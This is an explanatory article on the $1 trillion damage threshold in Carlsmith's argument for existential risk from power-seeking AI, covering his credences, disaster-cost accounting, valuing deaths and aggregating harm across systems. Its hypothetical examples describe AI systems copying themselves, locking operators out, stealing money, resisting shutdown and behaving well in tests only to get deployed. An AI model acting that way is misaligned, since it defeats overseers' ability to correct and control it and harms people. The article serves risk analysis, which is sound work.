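# Damage thresholds in estimates of catastrophic risk from power-seeking AI

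## The six-step argument and its trillion-dollar threshold

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems destroy humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving people alive with no control over their future. There are no past cases from which to estimate its probability, so some researchers use a risk decomposition. They split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. If one of the steps is a serious failure, the estimator has to specify how serious by setting a damage threshold, which is the amount of harm, usually in dollars, above which an event counts as high-impact in the estimate.

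The best-known threshold of this kind is $1 trillion, from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also does its own research on advanced AI. Carlsmith asks whether people will build AI systems, lose control of them, and permanently lose power to them. He sets aside other AI risks, such as the harm people might do with AI systems that obey them.

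### The terms of the argument

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A planning system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A strategically aware system has a model good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, makes plans, but it is not strategically aware because its model covers only the game.

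Carlsmith deliberately sets a low bar for "advanced" because he doubts that any single level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. His definition therefore includes some systems that he says might pose little threat even all together, and the later steps of the argument have to separate the dangerous cases from the rest.

Misaligned power-seeking is an AI system's effort to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. It could involve hacking into extra computers, making backup copies, lying to the people in charge or resisting shutdown. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price was still trying to do what its designers wanted, so Carlsmith does not count it as misaligned. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation.

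A system is practically aligned if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any input it will actually receive. Full alignment requires this for every physically possible input. A system with dangerous tendencies is practically but not fully aligned if it never receives the inputs that would trigger them. The argument concerns practical alignment with respect to power-seeking specifically.

Disempowerment means that almost all humans permanently lose power to AI systems. This does not require a single dominant system. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless relative to humans even though no one human or institution rules the world.

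### Six steps and six probabilities

The table states the six premises in plain words. All of them concern the period up to 2070, a date Carlsmith chose so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. For each premise, the table gives his 2021 credence, or subjective probability, followed by the probability that this premise and all the earlier ones are true.

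| By 2070 | Credence, given the earlier steps | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Practically aligned APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power if deployed but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
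| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of almost all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each number in the middle column is a conditional probability. The 80% for incentives, for example, is the chance that strong incentives to build APS systems will exist if such systems turn out to be feasible. If we imagine a thousand possible futures as seen from 2021, people can build APS systems in 650 of them. They also have strong incentives to do so in 520 of those, and aligned systems prove much harder to build than misaligned ones in 208 of the 520. High-impact failures happen in about 135 of the 208. Humanity loses power in 54 of those, and the loss is an existential catastrophe in 51, which gives the headline estimate of about 5%.

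The 135 futures imply a chance of about 13.5% that, by 2070, misaligned power-seeking will have caused damage on the scale of $1 trillion by this route. Someone who accepted all six credences and then learned that the first four steps had happened would have to raise their probability of existential catastrophe from 5% to 38%, the product of the last two credences.

Carlsmith explains the other credences briefly, considering how much they affect the product. The 65% for feasibility comes mainly from his own subjective forecast of AI progress, which draws on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He does not set out that forecast in the report, and he invites readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. A reader today who put feasibility at 100% and kept his other credences would get 20.8% for a high-impact failure and about 8% for the catastrophe. He puts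 incentives at 80% because planning and awareness look useful for the work people want done, though collections of specialised systems might do that work instead. He is openly unsure about alignment. He thinks training that selects hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, but some systems might behave well in tests only to get deployed. He admits that he has not thought very much about the 95%.

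The product is a lower bound even on his own view, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but calls the adjustment unprincipled.

### Why the argument needs a fourth step

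The third premise compares the difficulty of building two kinds of system, and it could be true even if nobody had yet deployed either. The fifth is about the loss of nearly all human power. The fourth premise covers the step between them, in which people deploy systems that seek power and the consequences are large.

The argument requires that AI systems seek power, not just that they cause harm. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and is meant to supply two towns, A and B. A problem with its objectives leads it, in certain storms, to send electricity only to A. The system is misaligned, and the people of town B may suffer badly, but nobody's long-term future is at stake. The system does not try to hack into more computers to work out better ways of supplying A, or resist when engineers come to take it off the grid. It can do only as much harm as its existing power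 allows, and it is hard to see why people would fail to notice and fix the fault before it became catastrophic. He draws the same contrast with a nuclear meltdown, where contamination is difficult to clean up but is not trying to spread.

The fourth step requires power-seeking that is "high-impact". A system that is practically misaligned in the relevant sense will, by definition, seek power on some input it actually receives, so deploying it guarantees some misaligned power-seeking. Much of this might be trivial. Carlsmith mentions a robot policeman that pins down the wrong person but otherwise takes instructions, and a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet before its laboratory notices and shuts it down. If incidents like these were enough, the fourth premise would amount to little more than the claim that somebody deploys a misaligned system, and nearly all the remaining doubt would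 concern the premise about disempowerment.

Carlsmith uses a dollar figure to clarify the vague term "high-impact". In the report's introduction, where he states the premise in full, he follows the term with "(say, collectively causing >$1 trillion dollars of damage)", and a footnote specifies 2021 dollars. The word "say" shows that a trillion dollars of damage, pooled across all the systems involved, is only an example of high impact. He is also loose with the figure when he gives reasons for his credence, where he writes of failures on the scale of "trillions of dollars". He does not derive the sum from anything, but he does compare it with the costs of some well-known disasters, including Hurricane Katrina.

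### Why 65%

The case for a high-impact failure depends heavily on the earlier steps. If there are strong incentives to build APS systems, and the ones that would seek power are much easier to build than safe ones but still look attractive, then people are probably building dangerous systems already, and at least some are tempted to use them. Carlsmith thinks this makes a high-impact failure much more likely, because many actors would face the temptation and some are far less careful than others. He expects the less responsible ones to go first and the rest to feel pressure to follow or fall behind. He is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a precedent. He is also pessimistic about making developers bear the consequences of the risks they take, since the largest consequences would fall on the distant future.

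That leaves a 35% chance that the step fails. Part of this comes from what he calls warning shots, in which people notice and correct misaligned power-seeking in comparatively weak systems. He expects a good number of these before any really large failure, so the fourth premise can hold only if people respond to them inadequately. The systems might also do less damage because they have limited abilities or short-term objectives. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that cause trillions of dollars in losses, including market pressure, regulation, self-interest and concern for other people.

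The point about incentives is strong, and it is where the size of the threshold most directly affects the credence, because people will presumably work harder to prevent a larger loss. Warning shots are less reassuring, for reasons Carlsmith gives himself. Recognising a problem does not solve it; he notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and warming was still getting worse when he wrote. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would catch. More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would get them corrected, so visible incidents could become rarer while the underlying problem remained, and people might mistake the decline for progress. Some developers may also understand the danger and carry on for profit or advantage.

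The reasons show whether various considerations raise or lower the probability, but they don't establish 65% rather than 50% or 80%. The 65% figure is one person's judgment after weighing them, and other people have reached different figures.

### How much weight the numbers bear

Carlsmith does not think he has formulated the premises precisely enough to "forecast" in the sense that a prediction market would need, where everyone must be able to agree afterwards on whether the event happened. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", but he gives them because a phrase like "significant risk" would be vaguer still, and because numbers make it easier for people to find where they disagree. He would welcome more precise premises, but warns that too much precision can exclude scenarios that ought to count. That warning applies to damage thresholds. A hard line at $1 trillion would be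 easier to apply than "high-impact", but it would exclude a failure that cost $900 billion.

He also has doubts about the multiplication. People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the steps as more independent than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra step lowers the result. As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), practically aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones (35%), and misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because he deliberately tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. The shorter version shows that the risk of catastrophe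 can be estimated without the dollar threshold, though it loses the separate 13.5% estimate for a disaster short of existential catastrophe.

When he used low-end and high-end values for the six premises, the final figure ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were most on his mind.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He didn't include new credences for the separate premises, so his view of the trillion-dollar premise at that point is unknown. If his credences for the last two premises hadn't changed, he must have come to think large failures more likely, with the probability of a high-impact failure rising from 13.5% to more than 26%. If his credences for the first four hadn't changed, he must have become less confident that humanity could recover from such a failure,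 with the chance that it becomes an existential catastrophe rising from 38% to more than 74%.

### Versions without the dollar figure

Some statements of the argument leave out the trillion-dollar threshold, including the abstract of Carlsmith's 2021 report, which refers only to "high-impact ways". In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), he announced an edited version less than half as long. The conclusion he quotes there repeats the estimate of more than 10% and describes misaligned systems "deployed anyway, to catastrophic effect", but gives no dollar figure. The shorter version became a chapter, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

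The chapter's formal statement of the premises seems to have dropped the figure too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critique of the argument by one of the book's editors, takes the six premises directly from the chapter. Thorstad lists two changes, which are stating each premise unconditionally and giving each a label. Neither would remove a dollar amount, and his fourth premise says only that some misaligned systems "will seek power over humans in high-impact ways". He adds that the 2021 report contains a slightly expanded version. However, his wording is nearly identical to the 2021 abstract, and the body of that report does give the figure, so a sum could still appear later in the chapter.

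*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) goes further. It lists Carlsmith's premises beside the claims it examines, and its counterpart to the fourth premise is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. This version has no dollar threshold and does not require high impact. It is a reasonable claim to look for evidence about, since researchers can observe small attempts at power-seeking in a laboratory but not trillion-dollar ones. However, it is also far easier to satisfy than Carlsmith's premise, so his 65% estimate does not apply to it.

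## What counts as a trillion dollars of damage

Carlsmith never defines damage, but he gives a sense of scale in a footnote listing the costs of three disasters: about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about $770 billion for the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. By these figures, a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Katrina, somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl, and about a sixteenth of what Covid-19 cost the United States.

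His fourth premise measures damage in 2021 dollars, adds it up across all the AI systems involved, and includes only damage from misaligned power-seeking. He doesn't say which kinds of loss belong in the total, what a death is worth in dollars, whether the cost of the response counts, whether to subtract benefits, or how many years of consequences to include. Any of these choices can change whether an event meets the threshold. The cost estimates for the three disasters don't resolve these questions either, because they include different things.

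### How the three disaster totals were built

The Katrina figure comes from NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency. Its disaster totals cover damage to buildings and their contents, vehicles, boats, roads, levees, power lines, offshore platforms and crops, plus the income that businesses lose while they are closed. NOAA's explainer on its method also lists restoration costs. The agency leaves out health care, environmental damage, wider supply-chain losses and any value for the lives lost, so it calls its estimates conservative. Pielke's *Billion Dollar Disasters* argues that the totals are inflated because NOAA claims to count only direct losses but includes lost business income, which is indirect. Whichever label is used, anyone who counts lost business income for Katrina should also count it for an AI incident when comparing the two.

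Carlsmith's Katrina figure also seems to be labeled with the wrong year's dollars. He labels it as 2021 dollars, but NOAA's *Costliest U.S. tropical cyclones tables updated* adjusted for inflation only to 2017, and WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, reported Katrina's total in those 2017 dollars as $160 billion. That is about $177 billion in 2021 dollars. A later NOAA list, *Costliest U.S. Tropical Cyclones*, puts the storm at $200 billion after further adjustment. The mismatch makes little difference, since a trillion 2021 dollars is still between five and six times Katrina's damage.

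The Chernobyl figure is much less reliable. Samet and Seo reviewed 20 earlier reports for *The Financial Costs of the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Disaster* (2016) and found no overall estimate, so they made a rough one. Belarus had estimated its damage from 1986 to 2015 at $235 billion. Ukraine had reported $198 billion over 25 years, or about $240 billion over 30 years. Belarus, Ukraine and Russia each had about a third of the 10 million people exposed, so Samet and Seo tripled the national figure and got around $700 billion. After a few years of inflation, that is close to Carlsmith's $770 billion. The method assumes that Russia's costs matched those of the other two countries, and Samet and Seo stress that the result is uncertain.

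Most of the Belarusian total, $191.7 billion of the $235 billion, is spending on coping with the accident rather than destroyed property. One breakdown lists $86 billion for "social protection of citizens", about $13 billion for treating contaminated areas and $5 billion for resettling people, but only $1.9 billion for damage to health. Samet and Seo point out that economists regard compensation as a transfer of money from one group to another, not as a cost of the disaster, so a strict economist might cut the total considerably. Samet and Seo also think the estimates miss much of the accident's lasting psychological harm, which may be its most expensive consequence. An OECD expert group concluded in 2000 that a nuclear accident has no single correct cost.

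The pandemic figure comes from *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, by the Harvard economists Cutler and Summers. They published it in October 2020, so the figure is a forecast, and they assumed that the United States would largely contain the virus by autumn 2021. The table follows the detailed calculations in their *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"*.

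| Loss | Cost | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | Official projections of US output for 2020–2030 made before the pandemic, minus those made in July 2020 |
| Early deaths | $4.4 trillion | 625,000 deaths at $7 million each |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | A third of about 3.2 million survivors of severe disease, each losing 35% of $7 million |
| Anxiety and depression | $1.6 trillion | 79 million more adults with symptoms for one year, at $20,000 each |
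| Total | $16.1 trillion | About 90% of one year's US output |

More than half of the total is therefore the dollar value that Cutler and Summers assign to death and ill health. The death toll in the second row starts from about 190,000 recorded Covid-19 deaths, adds another year of deaths at 5,000 a week, and raises the result by 40% to include extra deaths from other causes. The output row is the sum of eleven years of losses in 2012 dollars, with a loss in 2030 counted the same as one in 2020.

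If Cutler and Summers had followed NOAA's rules and left out death and illness, their total would have been at most $7.6 trillion. If they had counted only destroyed property, it would have been close to zero. The choice matters far less for Katrina, which killed about 1,400 people. At the official US value of a statistical life for 2021, those deaths would add about $16 billion to the storm's cost. The three disasters show roughly how big a trillion dollars is, but they can't show whether an event with $800 billion of property damage and 50,000 deaths meets the trillion-dollar threshold, because that depends on whether deaths are counted.

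### How economists put a price on deaths

Economists use the value of a statistical life to include deaths in a dollar total. It measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not the worth of any particular person, which Cutler and Summers say is impossible to price. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million.

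Governments use such values to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The U.S. Department of Transportation raises its value as prices and real incomes grow, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For a threshold in 2021 dollars, the appropriate figure is the department's 2021 value of $11.8 million. At that value, about 85,000 deaths would amount to a trillion dollars of damage without any other losses. At the $7 million that Cutler and Summers chose, it would take about 143,000 deaths.

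The same method can price harm before anyone knows who will die from it. Samet and Seo describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission multiplied a value of $9 million per life by the risk of harm from one unit of radiation dose to get a cost of about $5,100 per person per unit. An estimator could do the same calculation for an AI incident that poisoned a water supply, without waiting decades for the illnesses to appear.

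The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks, so it becomes less meaningful as an event threatens more of the population. This is not a serious problem near the threshold, where 85,000 deaths are about one in every 95,000 people alive, but it would be a problem for pricing the deaths of a billion people.

### One event, four totals

An invented example shows how much the choice of account matters. Several companies use AI systems to run power grids and factories. The systems have flawed objectives, and they copy themselves onto other machines and lock operators out to avoid being switched off. Transformers burn out, factories stand idle, and 60,000 people die when hospitals and homes lose power. After engineers regain control, the companies scrap a large amount of working equipment because copies might remain on it.

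| What the account includes | Amount added | Total | More than $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed property | $120 billion | $120 billion | No |
| Plus lost output | $500 billion | $620 billion | No |
| Plus 60,000 deaths at $10 million each | $600 billion | $1.22 trillion | Yes |
| Plus replaced equipment | $200 billion | $1.42 trillion | Yes |

The first account resembles an insurer's bill for physical damage. NOAA's method would give a figure between the first two, since it includes some lost business income but not losses further along supply chains. The total exceeds a trillion dollars only in the last two accounts, because of the deaths.

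A damage total for such an event must not count the same loss twice. The price of a factory already reflects the goods it will produce, so adding a destroyed factory's full value to all of its future output would overstate the loss. In the example, the $500 billion is output lost at places that the incident did not destroy.

If the deaths happen in a poorer country, where people can pay less to reduce their risks, the estimator might value each one at $1 million. The 60,000 deaths would then add $60 billion instead of $600 billion. Even including the replaced equipment, the total would fall to $880 billion, which is below the threshold. With everything else unchanged, that total reaches a trillion dollars only if each death is valued at $3 million or more.

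Whether a disaster counts as a trillion dollars of damage can depend on how deaths are valued. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed about 228,000 people, but a common estimate of its economic cost is only about $15 billion, because much of the property it destroyed was cheap. Adding $10 million per death brings the total to about $2.3 trillion, while adding $1 million per death brings it to about $243 billion. If deaths are left out, the tsunami ranks far below Hurricane Katrina.

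Lower values for poorer countries make little sense for the fourth premise, which is meant to pick out large failures of control over AI systems. A failure that kills 60,000 people is no smaller because the victims were poor. Lower values make some sense when a government is deciding how much of its own citizens' money to spend on safety, but a single value for every country, such as the US figure for 2021, would suit the premise better. Carlsmith does not choose one. He may have had a broad account of damage in mind, since he cites the pandemic total, which includes deaths, but he also cites the Katrina total without mentioning that it excludes deaths.

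### The cost of stopping the AI

In the example, the companies spent $200 billion replacing working equipment because they were afraid of what might still be on it. Whether such spending counts could matter more for AI than for storms, because people may have to search for hidden copies of an AI system. Carlsmith imagines a system that has made so many backups that people can't destroy them all without shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. Such a shutdown might cost many trillions of dollars even if the system had done little harm before it.

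Leaving such costs out would be strange, because a system that had spread everywhere could then count as a minor incident. Including them also fits existing practice. NOAA counts the cost of fighting wildfires as well as what the fires burn, and the Chernobyl total is largely spending on the response. The pandemic total includes response costs indirectly, since the lost output reflects closures and people's caution as well as sickness.

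But the category needs a limit. NOAA describes its totals as costs that would not have arisen without the event, which, taken literally, would include the cost of almost everything people do in response. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and he thinks this may have done more harm than good. He also expects that a frightening AI failure could lead to large bans on some automated systems. If the benefits lost through a ban counted as damage, a modest incident followed by a severe ban would pass the threshold, even though the ban might be a sign that people were correcting the problem. A reasonable rule is to count what people spend on containing the systems, removing them and repairing what they broke, and to exclude the cost of later laws and precautions against the next incident. Some cases would still be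 hard to classify. A two-week shutdown of the internet to remove a system is containment, but if governments extended it to a year out of caution, most of its cost would not count.

### Benefits, stolen money and long delays

An AI system that causes enormous damage may already have produced large benefits. Suppose one earns its users $2 trillion over ten years and then causes $1.2 trillion of damage while trying to keep control of its computers. If the estimator subtracts the benefits from the damage, the estimate will count no damage from the system.

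The fourth premise makes better sense if the systems' benefits are not subtracted from the damage. An earlier premise is that people have strong incentives to build these systems, so the systems are probably very valuable, and subtracting their benefits could make the fourth premise almost impossible to satisfy. Carlsmith also thinks that a misaligned system might gain power largely by peaceful means, including selling useful goods and services, so the benefits might be part of how it gained control. Disaster accounts generally don't subtract earlier benefits either. Samet and Seo, for example, do not deduct the value of the electricity that Chernobyl generated before the explosion.

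A figure for lost output does include some gains that offset losses. Cutler and Summers compare two projections for the whole economy, so firms that did well in the pandemic partly offset those that did badly. This is appropriate because those gains came from the same event as the losses, unlike the profits made in the years before the incident.

Carlsmith lists AI systems stealing money among the failures he can imagine. An economist may regard a person's theft of $100 billion as a transfer, since somebody still has the money. But if an AI system takes the money and uses it for its own ends, no human gains what the owners lost, so there is a good case for counting the full sum, minus any money that investigators recover.

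Whether damage reaches a trillion dollars also depends on how many years are counted. Ukrainian reports put Chernobyl's direct losses and expenses across the whole Soviet Union at $12.6 billion for 1986 to 1989. In 2016, Samet and Seo arrived at $700 billion, and they declined to project the costs to the 50-year mark because too much was uncertain. The damage from a large AI incident could also keep growing and pass a trillion dollars long after the event. Carlsmith's argument concerns the period up to 2070, but he does not say whether the damage has to accumulate by then or only the power-seeking has to take place. Anyone judging soon after an incident whether it meets the threshold would have to use a forecast, as Cutler and Summers did.

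### Inflation and a growing economy

Carlsmith sets the threshold in 2021 dollars, which accounts for inflation as long as people convert later losses to 2021 prices. If prices rise by 2% a year, an incident in 2070 would have to cost about $2.6 trillion in 2070 dollars to meet the threshold.

Using the wrong price year can change whether an event meets the threshold. The $700 billion figure for Chernobyl adds up costs from three decades. Treating the whole sum as 1986 dollars and adjusting it for US inflation would give about $1.7 trillion in 2021 dollars, which would put Chernobyl over the threshold. Inflation adjustment has a milder effect on NOAA's list of billion-dollar disasters. NOAA restates past losses in current prices but keeps the cutoff at $1 billion, so disasters that once fell short join the list over time (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

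Even in 2021 prices, a trillion dollars becomes a smaller share of world output as the economy grows. World output in 2021 was a little under $100 trillion, so the threshold was about 1% of annual output. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, it will be more than four times as large by 2070, and the threshold will be about a quarter of 1%. Growth could be much faster in the futures that the fourth premise describes, because people there have strong incentives to build systems that outperform the best humans at work such as scientific research. At 10% a year, an economy grows almost sevenfold in 20 years.

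A richer world also has more to lose. NOAA names growth in population and material wealth as an important cause of rising disaster costs in the United States, particularly because much of that growth took place on coasts, on floodplains and near forests prone to wildfire. The dollar value assigned to a death rises too if the estimator follows the Department of Transportation and ties it to real incomes. An AI incident of a given physical size would therefore be more likely to cross the threshold in 2060 than in 2030, although the world of 2060 could absorb the loss more easily. Read literally, the threshold stays at a trillion 2021 dollars. But Carlsmith offered the sum to illustrate "high-impact", and it may not be a good illustration decades later. A threshold set as a share of world output would rise with economic growth.

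### The damage has to come from misaligned power-seeking

Many expensive failures would not count, however much they cost. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. An outage like this would fail Carlsmith's test even if it cost $2 trillion, because the software was not making plans or trying to keep control of the computers. Once engineers knew what was wrong, they could delete the faulty file and restart the machines.

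Whether the outage counts depends on what caused it. If a highly capable AI system had written the update and made an honest mistake, the damage still would not count, because the problem would be the system's competence rather than its objectives. If the system had planted the fault to gain access to the computers, against its designers' intentions, the damage would count. All three versions of the outage could cost the same, and investigators might need a long time to find out which had happened.

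Other researchers include a wider range of causes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, study what they call loss of control and use economic impact as a proxy for how severe and lasting an event is. They include events caused by misalignment or by "pure malfunctions". A runaway system with sound objectives but a serious bug could therefore count as a loss-of-control event under their definition, though the damage it caused would not count towards Carlsmith's trillion dollars.

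Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to distinguish problems with a system's objectives from other faults, and he doubts that the distinction is always deep. He says one could, if necessary, stop talking about alignment and look at unintended behaviour, or at catastrophic behaviour whatever its source. That would make the damage much easier to attribute, but it would also include accidents that engineers can fix without resistance from the system, which his argument is not about.

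If a developer thinks it quite likely that a system will seek power and deploys it anyway, Carlsmith still classes the power-seeking as unintended, so the resulting damage counts. One could say that the developer in some sense intended the result, and Carlsmith concedes that his choice isn't particularly principled. The choice matters for his 65% estimate because he expects the less responsible developers to take such gambles.

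Power-seeking can also cause a trillion dollars of damage indirectly. Suppose an AI system steals $50 billion to buy computing power, the theft sets off a run on the banks, and the recession that follows costs $1.5 trillion. Under NOAA's test, the whole amount counts because none of it would have happened without the theft. A critic might blame badly regulated banks for most of the recession and the AI system for only part of it. Carlsmith writes of power-seeking "causing" the damage, which fits either view. NOAA's test is easier to apply because it doesn't require dividing up the blame, but under it a fairly minor act of power-seeking could meet the threshold if it struck a fragile financial system.

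## Adding up harm from many AI systems

The fourth premise of Carlsmith's argument concerns the damage that misaligned AI systems do "collectively", and the fifth concerns whether their power-seeking scales "in aggregate" to the disempowerment of almost all humans. No single system has to cause a trillion dollars of damage or end up in charge. The relevant figure is therefore aggregate damage, the total harm from all the relevant systems and incidents.

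Carlsmith explains why he counts the combined harm from many systems when he discusses why people might deploy dangerous ones. One company's decision to deploy may barely raise the risk of disaster, because its system will probably behave well or couldn't do much harm if it misbehaved. But the risks build up over time and across many companies, and uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe "even if no single system or deployment event is the cause". He compares this to climate change, where emitters suffer little of the harm from their own emissions, but notes that a large AI failure could quickly hurt the people who deployed the system.

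This reasoning covers both small probabilities and small losses. Suppose 1,000 companies each deploy a system with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least one system causes that damage is about 63%. That case meets the fourth premise even without the word "collectively", because a single system causes enough damage on its own. The word matters when every loss is well below the threshold and only the sum exceeds it.

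The fifth premise also counts the combined effect of many systems, through the phrase "in aggregate." Carlsmith would consider the human position "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways while also driving most of the world's science and economic growth. But the premise requires only that "some of" the power-seeking scales to a takeover, so most of the systems that contributed to the damage might play no part in it.

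### One large failure or 20,000 small ones

A single AI system could cause $1 trillion of damage while fighting to keep control of a continent's banks and power grids. Alternatively, 20,000 systems could each cause $50 million of damage in separate incidents over ten years, by stealing money or sabotaging the equipment that would replace them. That would average 2,000 incidents and $100 billion of damage a year, or about 0.1% of world output in 2021. Both scenarios meet the fourth premise, but a law that counts only harm from a single incident would cover just the first.

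The single failure looks more dangerous. A system that can do a trillion dollars of damage before anyone stops it has shown it can gain a great deal of power and keep it against opposition. None of the 20,000 has shown it can do more than $50 million of damage, and something limited the loss each time. The world economy could also bear losses of $100 billion a year for a long time.

The small failures may be more worrying than their size suggests. Ten years of them would show that developers were still deploying systems with serious faults. Carlsmith expects high-profile failures to bring recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, but companies might accept a steady run of $50 million losses as a cost of doing business. He also says a misaligned system with long-term goals could behave well for years after deployment, then start seeking power once other systems had disrupted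 society enough to make the attempt worth the risk. The 20,000 failures might be creating that opportunity for misaligned systems that nobody has detected.

How much power the systems accumulate depends largely on whether they keep what they gain. If people shut each one down and recover the money it stole, the systems will be no more powerful after ten years than at the start. If each steals $50 million and keeps it, they will hold $1 trillion in total.

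Carlsmith gives his fifth step a single credence, 40%, across all the futures that meet the fourth premise. That credence is therefore an average over futures with large failures and futures with scattered ones, weighted by how common each kind is. The numbers in this table are invented to show how such an average could come to 40%.

| Type of future | Share of futures meeting the fourth premise | Chance of disempowerment | Contribution to the average |
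|---|---|---|---|
| One large failure | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Many small failures | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Both types | 100% | 40% | 40% |

If scattered failures made up 80% of these futures instead of half, the average would fall to 22%, even though neither type of failure would be less dangerous. Carlsmith doesn't say what mix he had in mind, but he says things would be "looking dire" by the time damage reached a trillion dollars, which fits one enormous failure better than a decade of small ones. Based on the table's numbers, someone who had watched the 20,000 incidents happen should put the chance of disempowerment at 10% rather than the 40% average.

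An estimator could drop "collectively" and count only large failures. The fourth credence would fall from 65% to 32.5%, and the fifth would rise from 40% to 70%. The fifth would be easier to interpret, but the product of the two would fall from 26% to about 23% because the estimate would exclude futures in which scattered failures lead to disempowerment.

### The time window and the baseline

The only time limit in the premise is 2070. If APS systems came into use in 2030, damage of $25 billion a year would reach $1 trillion by 2070. That annual rate is equivalent to one Hurricane Katrina a little less often than every six years. If the damage had to occur within one year, the 20,000 incidents would cause only a tenth of the amount required.

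A short window covers only emergencies, while a long one also includes chronic problems that leave people more time to respond. A one-year window would fit the term "high-impact" better, but it would exclude slow failures that might matter just as much. The window should also start on any date. With calendar years, a $1.2 trillion disaster that ran from October to March could be counted as two $600 billion disasters, neither of which would meet the threshold.

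Some of the harm might have happened anyway. Suppose that if the AI systems had not stolen $50 million from each of the 20,000 victims, human criminals would have stolen $30 million from each. The systems then made each victim only $20 million worse off, so the total harm falls from $1 trillion to $400 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit defends this way of measuring harm in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argues that an act harms people only if they would have been better off had the agent acted differently.

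The net figure is a sensible measure of damage, but it understates the systems' gains. Each system still has $50 million to spend on computers or influence, no matter who would otherwise have had the money. The fifth premise is about power, so the gross figure may be more relevant to it.

### Losses with more than one cause

Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise gets harder when several systems contribute to the same loss. Suppose one AI system disables the safety controls on a power grid and another locks engineers out of the backup generators, both to avoid being shut down. The resulting blackout costs $100 billion and would not have happened without both systems. Each system therefore made a $100 billion difference, and adding the two gives $200 billion, twice the actual loss.

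If either system could have caused the whole blackout alone, the error goes the other way. Removing only one system would have changed nothing, so each made a difference of zero.

| How the two systems cause the loss | Difference made by each | Sum of the differences | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each causes a separate half | $50 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Both are necessary | $100 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
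| Either is sufficient | $0 | $0 | $100 billion |

Parfit has an example of each problem. In one, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers all join a mission. Each rescuer can truthfully claim to have saved a hundred lives with the others' help, so their claims add up to 400 lives. In the other, two gunmen fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim. Neither gunman made a difference, but together they killed someone. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, observes that Parfit's case for considering sets of acts rests mainly on overdetermined harms like this one, which have more causes than necessary.

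An estimator can solve this problem for aggregate damage by comparing the actual world with one in which people deployed the same systems but none of them sought power in misaligned ways. This removes all the misaligned power-seeking at once, and the difference in damage is $100 billion in every row of the table.

Splitting the loss equally between the systems would also give the right total, but it leads to bad decisions. In Parfit's rescue case, a rescuer credited with only a quarter of the hundred lives would appear to do more good by leaving to save fifty other people alone, but the hundred would then die. Similarly, if both AI systems are necessary for the blackout, a regulator who shuts down either one prevents $100 billion of damage, not $50 billion.

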